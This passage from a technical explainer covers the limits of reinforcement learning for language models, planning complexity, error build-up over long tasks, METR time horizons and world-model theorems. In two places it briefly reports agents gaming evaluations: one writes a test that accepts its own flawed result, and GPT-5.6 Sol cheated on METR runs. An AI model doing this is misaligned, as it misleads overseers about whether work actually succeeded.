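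Better pre-training doesn't remove the barrier either. If there are too few labelled examples to reach an error of ε directly, any supervised method can end up no better than random guessing on a fraction ε of prompts. If there are enough, the base model already has an error of about ε, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

With process rewards, the checker shows after each token whether the response so far is correct, as the clicking combination lock does after each symbol. In the worst case, this replaces k^N with N × k in the number of queries.

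Consider 20 choices with two options each. If only the finished sequence earns a reward, random guessing takes 2^20 tries on average, or about a million. If a checker confirms each choice, it takes two guesses per choice on average, or 40 in total. A base model that is better than random changes the first number far more than the second:

| Base model's chance of each right choice | Average tries when only the result earns a reward | Average guesses when each choice is checked |
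|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 60% | 27,351 | 33 |
| 70% | 1,253 | 29 |
| 90% | 8 | 22 |

The quality of the base model's guesses matters even with process rewards. A language model chooses each token from perhaps 100,000 options, so N × k is 100 million for a 1,000-token response. Step-by-step checking is practical only if the base model usually ranks the right token near the top.

In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result, learning requires exponentially many reward queries, whereas Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few. The two results make different assumptions about the reward. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are linear in the features, so the reward of one response gives information about the rewards of others. When only one exact sequence earns a reward, a wrong answer with 19 correct choices scores the same as one with none.

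In a simulation with 128-token responses, 4 of 32 groups of prompts started with a probability of success below 10^−12. Training with outcome rewards left all four below that level, while process rewards raised their average probability of success. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 500 mathematics problems and found some that neither version solved. This is weaker evidence of a barrier because they drew only 64 answers per problem, and would usually have missed a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

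### The dispute over pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) recounts how Yang Yue and colleagues used it in 2025 to argue that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. The models trained with reinforcement learning beat the base models on a single attempt, but the base models often caught up when k was large.

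Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. Reinforcement learning raises the first success rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero, because none of the second problem's rare successes appeared in the training samples. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3% to 47.5%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

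Other experiments that Qu describes found real gains from reinforcement learning. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)), and the models then learned the combination through reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pre-training and improved success even at large k, where a model gets many attempts at each problem. When their models went through supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning mostly made them more consistent at what they could already do.

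Qu argues that these results describe models in different starting states, and tested this on three small models. The task was to apply two operations to five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit (so that 9 becomes 2). All three models learned each operation almost perfectly. Some versions also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. Success per attempt on new combinations changed as follows:

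| Worked combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations, but this was not enough, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. Gemma did equally badly on the test problems, but its training logs showed that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were enough to start learning. In the versions that started with few successes, pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts) also rose, from 18% to 48% for Qwen3 with 100 examples. Training therefore did more than make common answers more common, though the result also fits the theory, in which a low but nonzero success rate is enough. The task is artificial,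 and Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that testing skills separately predicts anything beyond what the success rate on whole problems does.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, report that dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding the final answer raised its success rate to 10.2%. When a second language model gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2%. In another test, a smaller model initially produced a particular film quotation about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding closeness to the quotation raised this to nearly 50%, compared with 10% when only an exact match was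 rewarded.

These effects are large, but the behaviour was already present to some degree. A success rate of 3.9% means a coverage coefficient of at most about 26, so the theorems don't predict that outcome rewards must fail. In the quotation task, rewarding only the exact quotation raised a different model's success rate from 3.5% to 99.9%. Clay and colleagues also tested dense rewards after training the competition model to avoid the right answer, which it then never gave in 128 attempts. The model earned more partial credit but still did not give the right answer. The experiments show that dense rewards can make learning much faster, but not that they can create an ability from nothing.

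The same paper helps explain why some Qwen models improve at mathematics when their rewards are random, as Rulin Shao and colleagues found. An answer that the model gives often also receives random rewards often, so training makes it even more likely. This helped when the prompts were a narrow set of mathematics problems that the model usually got right. But the score of another model, OLMo 3, fell from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics after training on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards.

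*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample to the claim that outcome rewards cannot raise pass@k. Yuan and Xie trained language models on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, and rewarded them only for solving the whole puzzle. They gave one version of Qwen3-4B the starting position and the moves so far, and gave another the current board. Reinforcement learning lowered pass@128 on Sokoban from 22% to 4% for the first version and raised it from 28% to 81% for the second.

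Yuan and Xie attribute much of the difference to whether the model treats different routes to the same board as the same situation. With four directions, there are about 10^12 sequences of 20 moves, but many of them lead to the same board. A model that sees the board can apply what it learned about a position however it got there. The comparison exaggerates how much ordinary models would benefit from seeing the board, because Yuan and Xie did not let either version write a chain of thought. The version without the board had to track the position in a single pass, which fixed-depth transformers do badly.

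### Does the barrier apply to frontier training?

Real training changes the features as well as the final layer. The lower bounds still hold, since a richer class of models that includes the linear ones also includes their hard cases, but those cases become a poorer guide to real training. When the features can change, success on one problem may make the solution to another more likely, and a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often this happens on real problems. The guarantees for efficient algorithms such as SpannerSampling cover only linear models. They may still be a fair guide where training stays close to the linear regime, as fine-tuning often does, but it is unclear whether long reinforcement learning runs do.

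The assumption of one correct answer matters even more. If the base model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, the whole solution has a probability of about 10^−46. Yet the model might solve the problem half the time, because it can word a correct solution in a huge number of ways. An outcome reward depends on the combined probability of all these wordings, which the coverage coefficient already accounts for. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the response only if nearly every deviation from one particular text is a mistake.

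Developers can also change the prompts. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues concerns one prompt, and the coverage principle assumes that pre-training and later training use the same distribution of prompts. A developer whose model solves a problem once in a million attempts can first train it on easier versions or on worked examples. If that raises the success rate to once in a thousand, the remaining search is a thousand times shorter, and the theorem applies to the improved model with a smaller C. Qu's 100 worked combinations had this effect.

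Accurate process rewards would avoid the barrier, but Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn them. A checker that misjudges 5% of steps makes at least one mistake in 64% of 20-step solutions. Their process reward also confirms that the response so far leads to the answer, whereas a program that checks proofs confirms only that each step is valid, and many valid steps don't help complete the proof. For an agent that repairs software, the number of passing tests gives partial credit, but an edit that makes one more test pass may still move the code further from the right repair.

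Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts one draws from the base model. If the base model produces the answer to a problem with probability 1 in 100 million, a developer that draws a billion attempts will almost certainly find it. An evaluation with 256 attempts would find it only about once in 400,000 repetitions, so the measured pass@256 would almost always be zero even though the base model could already produce the answer.

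## How hard planning is, and how errors build up over long tasks

The limits on reinforcement learning come mostly from what an agent doesn't know about its environment. But even an agent that knows exactly what every action does may be unable to find a sequence of actions that reaches its goal.

### Short descriptions, long plans

Classical planning is the simplest version of this problem. Nothing is random, and the agent sees the whole state, which is a list of yes-or-no facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. For example, driving a truck from one city to another requires a road between them, and afterwards the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first.

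Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the set of problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than a power of the input length, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem in this set. Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for PSPACE-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

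Planning is hard partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. Suppose 50 facts represent the binary digits of a number. They all start at 0, and the goal is to make them all 1. There is one action for each digit, which changes that digit from 0 to 1 and resets all lower digits to 0, and it is available only when all the lower digits are 1. Exactly one action is available at each point before the goal, and it adds 1 to the number, so the agent has to count through every number up to 2^50 − 1. The problem's description fits on a page, but the plan has about 10^15 steps and would take about 36 years at a million steps a second.

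Bylander's proof uses the same idea with an arbitrary program in place of the counter. One set of facts records what is in each memory cell, another records which instruction comes next, and each action carries out one instruction. A plan exists only if the program eventually accepts its input, so a general planner could determine whether any program with limited memory accepts its input.

A planner can decide whether a plan exists without storing the plan. To find out whether one state can reach another within 2^k steps, it tries every possible midpoint and checks the two halves in turn, reusing the same memory. With n true-or-false facts there are at most 2^n states, so n rounds of halving are enough and the planner never stores more than about n states at once. The method uses little memory but a huge amount of time.

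Real agents have a limited number of steps, which helps only partly. If the plan's length is capped at a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, planning becomes NP-complete, and no known efficient method always solves such problems either.

### Planning without seeing the state

When an agent sees the full state and the states are few enough to list, value iteration finds the best policy quickly, even if outcomes are random. If the agent receives only partial observations, the best action can depend on everything it has seen. With 10 possible observations per step, there are 10^20 possible histories after 20 steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon in this setting, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is PSPACE-hard even when the states are listed one by one.

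Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon, meaning that no algorithm can determine, in every case, whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. Their proof uses environments where the agent sees nothing useful, so its plan is a fixed string of actions. A string has a high chance of success only if it spells out the complete run of a program that stops. A planner that always gave the right answer could therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

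Discounting makes an approximate answer computable, so undecidability is no longer the obstacle. With γ = 0.99, all rewards more than 459 steps ahead add up to less than 1% of the maximum value, so an algorithm can ignore them and search a finite tree. In practice, the tree is usually far too large to search.

### Looking ahead by sampling

An agent can act without a complete policy by working out a good action for its current state, taking it and planning again. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed in 1999 that the amount of computation this takes need not depend on the number of states.

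Their algorithm, sparse sampling, uses a simulator to draw C possible next states for each action. It repeats this from each sampled state, to a depth of H steps. Then it works backwards, estimating each action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of its C sampled next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy of this average depends on C and not on how many next states are possible. Each level of the tree adds a similar error, and discounting keeps the total bounded.

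With A actions and C samples of each, the tree has about (AC)^H branches when looking H steps ahead. For 10 actions and 100 samples each, looking 3 steps ahead takes about a billion samples, whether the environment has a thousand states or 10^30. Looking 10 steps ahead takes 10^30 samples. The method therefore avoids exponential growth in the number of facts, but the samples it needs grow exponentially with the horizon. The silent combination lock shows that no method can avoid this growth in every environment, since a simulator of the lock reveals nothing until someone tries the right sequence.

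Practical programs distribute their samples less evenly. AlphaGo mostly explored moves that a neural network rated highly, and it used another network to estimate who would win instead of searching every line to the end of the game.

### Why many planning problems are easier

Planning programs also rely on estimates of how far a state is from the goal. Bylander found that planning becomes easy if no action ever makes a fact false and no precondition requires a fact to be false. The planner can then keep applying available actions until nothing new becomes true. Many planners therefore ignore the effects that make facts false, solve the simplified problem, and use the length of that solution as their estimate. They search the states with the lowest estimates first. The estimate is a good guide in many practical problems, but in the counter problem it is 50 steps instead of 10^15.

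Finding any valid plan can also be much easier than finding the shortest. In Blocksworld, an agent rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. It can always put every block on the table and then build the target stacks, which takes at most two moves per block, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that even deciding whether a puzzle can be solved is PSPACE-complete.

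Language models have recently become good at such problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. They gave the models no tools and counted a task as solved only if a separate program verified the plan. They compared the models with leading planners, which had 30 minutes per task. They also replaced all names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner but removes hints that a language model could use. These are the results for the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

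| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| All eight domains (360 tasks) | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Earlier studies had concluded that language models could not plan. On one set of planning tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but GPT-5 solved 205, including one with a valid plan of 1,729 steps. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in an older benchmark.

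These results are consistent with Bylander's theorem. Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld often began by unstacking everything, and the models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. Gemini recognised four of the domains from their structure even with random names, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. But in the four it did not recognise, it solved nearly as many tasks as with the normal names. The planners still use far less computation, often needing only seconds on one processor core, and they are clearly better at finding shortest plans.

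### Planning with a wrong model

So far the planner has had a correct description of its environment. Now suppose the agent plans with a slightly wrong model and then acts in the real environment. Let ε be the largest difference, over all states, actions and sets of next states, between the model's probability of reaching that set and the true probability. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and acts for H steps.

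Take a fixed policy and imagine running it in the real environment for the first t steps and in the model for the rest. With t = 0, its expected total reward is the value that the model predicts. With t = H, it is the true value. Raising t by one changes the environment for a single step. If that is step t, the change affects the distribution of the next state by at most ε, and at most H − t points are still to come, so the expected total changes by at most ε(H − t). Adding up all the steps gives

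|predicted value − true value| ≤ ε((H−1) + (H−2) + … + 0) = εH(H−1)/2.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 1998. With discounted rewards and no fixed end, the bound is γε/(1−γ)². A policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the true optimum by at most twice this bound, because the model's value estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

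For ε = 0.1%, the prediction can be off by about 5 points out of 100 over 100 steps, and by about 500 points out of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, H, partly because a longer task has more total reward to lose. If the agent instead receives a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, the same argument gives a bound of εH.

The bound is nearly exact when mistakes are permanent, but errors build up more slowly the better the agent can recover. Suppose an agent earns a point for each step it spends on a ledge, and the model leaves out a 0.1% chance per step of falling off for good. Over 100 steps, the model predicts 100 points, but the agent earns 95.2 on average. If the agent could climb back after missing one step's reward, it would lose only about 0.1 points.

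The lemma also requires the model to be accurate in every state the policies in question may reach. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, which tends to lead it to states where the model's predictions are too optimistic. A low average error on recorded data does not rule this out. Whether a trained agent has such a model at all is a separate question.

### Learning by copying an expert

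In behaviour cloning, an agent trains on an expert's recorded decisions, which seldom show how to recover from the agent's own mistakes. Recordings of a careful driver, for example, rarely show the driver steering back from the edge of the road.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how much a learner that imitates an expert can lose through its mistakes. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the expert's situations, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. In a task of T steps, the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and that mistake can spoil the remaining T − t + 1 steps, including step t itself. The total expected loss is therefore at most εT(T+1)/2, which is of order T²ε. At an error rate of 0.1%, a learner could lose about half of a 1,000-step task on average.

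A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and retraining on the answers. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most u, the total loss is then of order uTε.

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this rate may itself fall as tasks get longer. The simplest case has a deterministic expert and a learner that chooses from a finite class of deterministic policies that includes the expert's. Count each complete demonstration as one example, and count the learner as wrong if it departs from the expert anywhere in it. The bound for models that make no training mistakes then applies. To keep the share of episodes with any departure below q,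 with probability at least 1−δ,

n = (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / q

demonstrations are enough, where |Π| is the number of policies. If 1,000 bits specify the policy, about 70,000 demonstrations bring the chance of any departure below 1%, whether a task has 10 steps or 10,000. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the learner loses at most qR.

This is compatible with the earlier bound. If q stays at 1% while tasks grow from 100 steps to 1,000, the average chance of a first mistake at a given step falls from 0.01% to 0.001%. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions, so the learner can learn more about each decision from the same number of demonstrations.

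The guarantee again worsens with task length if the learner needs a separate rule for each step, because ln|Π| then grows with the number of steps. The result also assumes realizability, which fails if, for example, a programmer's edits depended on a conversation missing from the recording. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives more general versions that use the logarithmic loss, the usual loss in language-model training, and allow randomness in the expert's actions. In these versions, the error falls more slowly as the number of demonstrations grows.

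### Does a small error rate doom a long task?

Many people argue that language models cannot do long tasks because their errors build up. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a version of this argument in 2023 about generating text one token at a time. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%, after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000.

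The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. Suppose that a check after every step catches some of the mistakes, and that the agent then redoes the step with the same 1% chance of error:

| Share of mistakes caught | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 36% |

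A check that catches nine in ten of an agent's mistakes lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long with the same reliability, and redoing the steps that fail the check adds only about 1% to the work.

Even occasional checks help. If the agent can test only the finished 1,000-step task, it needs about 23,000 complete attempts on average. If it can test and save its work every 100 steps, each stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 2,700 steps.

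How much retrying helps depends on whether a second attempt has an independent chance of success. An agent that misunderstood the instructions will probably make the same mistake again, and it may write a test that accepts the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives some evidence of how common this is. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take human experts 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Retrying could have helped on the remaining third, where some runs succeeded and others failed. If every run had had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

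The argument also leaves out mistakes that concern the plan rather than a single step. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan and then act with the plan in their context. On Mind2Web, a test of using websites, one of the models carried out plans of 4 or 5 steps in the declared order 31.5% of the time, and plans of more than 10 steps 4% of the time. A constant chance of departing from the plan at each step would produce a similar drop. If that chance is fitted to the plans of 4 or 5 steps, the predicted figure for an 11-step plan is about 6%. These figures don't measure errors directly, because longer plans probably belong to harder tasks and leaving a plan is sometimes right.

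When ordinary software enforced the structure of the plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on repairing real software. The best method on the household tasks tried several plans and kept the best result, so some of that gain probably came from repeated attempts.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 study from Apple by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, seemed to support the pessimists. It tested reasoning models on increasingly large puzzles and found that their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included the solution method. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time and may never place a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles it. The models failed at about 10 disks,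 or 1,023 moves.

A small constant error rate would produce a similar collapse. A model that gets each move wrong 0.1% of the time would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12. A sudden drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped reasoning at that size. But plan length can't explain everything the Apple researchers found, because one model made up to about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than 5 in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution.

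Alex Lawsen published a reply within days. The larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the study had marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles. The longest lists of moves also came close to the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves, several models wrote a correct one. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated parts of the study. A model given only solvable river-crossing puzzles solved ones with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they could give their moves in stages, so output limits were only part of the explanation.

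Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a small language model for one move at a time, gave it the current position and the strategy, and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time, independently, and all the wrong votes agree, a wrong move wins about once in a million. A run of this length would succeed about a third of the time. Halving the error rate per vote would raise that to nearly 90%. The experiment shows that errors on individual steps need not limit how long a task can be, but its designers had already divided the task into steps that the model could do.

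### How long a task can agents complete?

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is one half, according to a fitted curve. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

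Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and an agent's horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

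In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this hypothesis because of a new analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the success rate is 2^(−(t/T50)^k). With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimate was below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. These values make a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

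| Task length | Constant failure rate | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T50 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times T50 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times T50 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So the popular argument underestimates how often agents succeed at very long tasks, at least on METR's suite, and overestimates how often they succeed at short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 99% horizon would be nearly 9 minutes with a constant failure rate but about half a minute with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon with any confidence, though much useful work requires 99% reliability.

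The failure rate can fall over time even if agents never recover from their mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half have a 10% risk. After an hour, almost every run that hasn't failed is on a safer task, so the average risk has fallen even though each task's risk is constant. Ord had already pointed out this possibility in his first paper, and it fits METR's finding that the same agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others of similar length.

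Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI separately from how long they take humans. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the failure rate per minute of human working time were constant, an agent that succeeds on half of 30-minute tasks should succeed on 95% of 2-minute tasks. That difference is hard to reconcile with the tasks being almost equally difficult.

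By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on whether runs in which the model cheated count as failures or successes. METR did not consider any of the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates robust.

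The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

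On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and early 2025, it doubled about every 7 months. A 40-hour week is 600 times GPT-4's 4 minutes. If failure rates were constant throughout a task, the rate per minute of human work would have had to fall by a similar factor between these models. Arguments that multiply a fixed error rate do not account for this change.

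These gains are clearest where a program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were rated "clearly below the bar". The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checking and retrying can't help much when the agent is poor at recognising good work.

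Horizons also appear to be much shorter on the work that AI companies' own staff assign. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a separate index of model ability, and part from requests that nobody could have completed as stated. If one request in five were impossible, an agent that completed all the others would succeed only 80% of the time.

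## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its world

The simulation lemma shows that an accurate model of the environment is enough for good planning, but not that an agent that acts well must have one. An ideal Bayesian agent has a model by definition, but developers train many agents to map observations to actions without building in a predictor of what happens next. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no such predictor, because an agent can keep looking at the world. Several recent theorems show that agents with certain broad abilities must nevertheless have learned how their environment responds to their actions.

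Zhu notes that people use "world model" for things as different as learned simulators and video generators. In most of these theorems, the term means an estimate of how likely each next state is after each action in each state (the transition probabilities).

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, such as thermostats, that respond to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They inferred from this that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

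Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than that. In the proof, a regulator is successful if the outcome has low entropy, meaning roughly that it varies little. Acting at random never reduces this variation, so the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule may prescribe the same action in every state. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its heater is off. Leaving the heater off is then optimal, so by this definition "always off" is a model of the weather. Success also depends only on how little the temperature varies, so a regulator that kept the cellar at a steady 40 degrees would be equally successful.

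### Adapting to change requires knowledge of causes

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a stronger result in 2024. They showed that if an agent keeps making good decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model of the variables that affect its reward.

Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings rain. Someone who knows only that the needle and the rain go together can plan well as long as nothing changes, but will take an umbrella for no reason if a child pushes the needle by hand. To respond correctly both to a tampered needle and to a real change in pressure, they must know what causes what. The proof varies the probability of such changes and finds where the agent's decision flips, which gives an equation for an unknown probability.

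An agent needs to know less to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues point out that it can plan for any such goal using only the transition probabilities, which generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that these models can predict the effect of an action but not, in general, what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, if two treatments each cure half of all patients, we can't tell from those rates whether a patient who wasn't cured by the first would have been cured by the second.

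### What an agent's choices reveal

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment is a finite MDP without rewards, with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the full state, and never acts at random.

A sub-goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several such sequences, completing any one of which counts as success. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time.

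The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

sqrt(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose a robot's attempt to grip a cup succeeds with an unknown probability P. The procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a number of attempts, say 25, and a number k, starting from 0.
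2. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can flash a red light and then make 25 attempts of which at most k succeed, or flash a green light and then make 25 attempts of which more than k succeed.
3. Record which light the robot flashes. There is no need to watch the attempts.
4. Raise k by one and repeat until the robot switches from green to red. Divide that k by 25 to get the estimate.

The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed. It can always return to the cup for another attempt, because every state is reachable and there is no time limit. Its only real decision is therefore which light to flash, and it should bet on the more likely result. If P is 0.5, the probability of more than 11 successes is 65%, of more than 12 is 50%, and of more than 13 is 35%. A perfect robot switches at 12 or 13, so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

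An imperfect robot may bet on the less likely result, but only if it is nearly as likely as the other. If the robot switches at k, then "at most k" and "at least k" must each have a probability of at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), which is 47% for δ = 0.1. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, k is then within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the average number of successes. The standard deviation is 2.5, so k is within 2.64 of the average, and dividing by the 25 attempts gives an error of at most 0.105. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one to make it and one to get the required result, and the light adds one more. The depth is therefore 51, for which the formula also gives sqrt(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105.

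The bound is conservative. In this example, a robot with δ = 0.1 would still have to switch at 12 or 13, because 35% is far below nine tenths of 65%. Richens and colleagues also show that for small δ and large n the error shrinks faster than the bound does.

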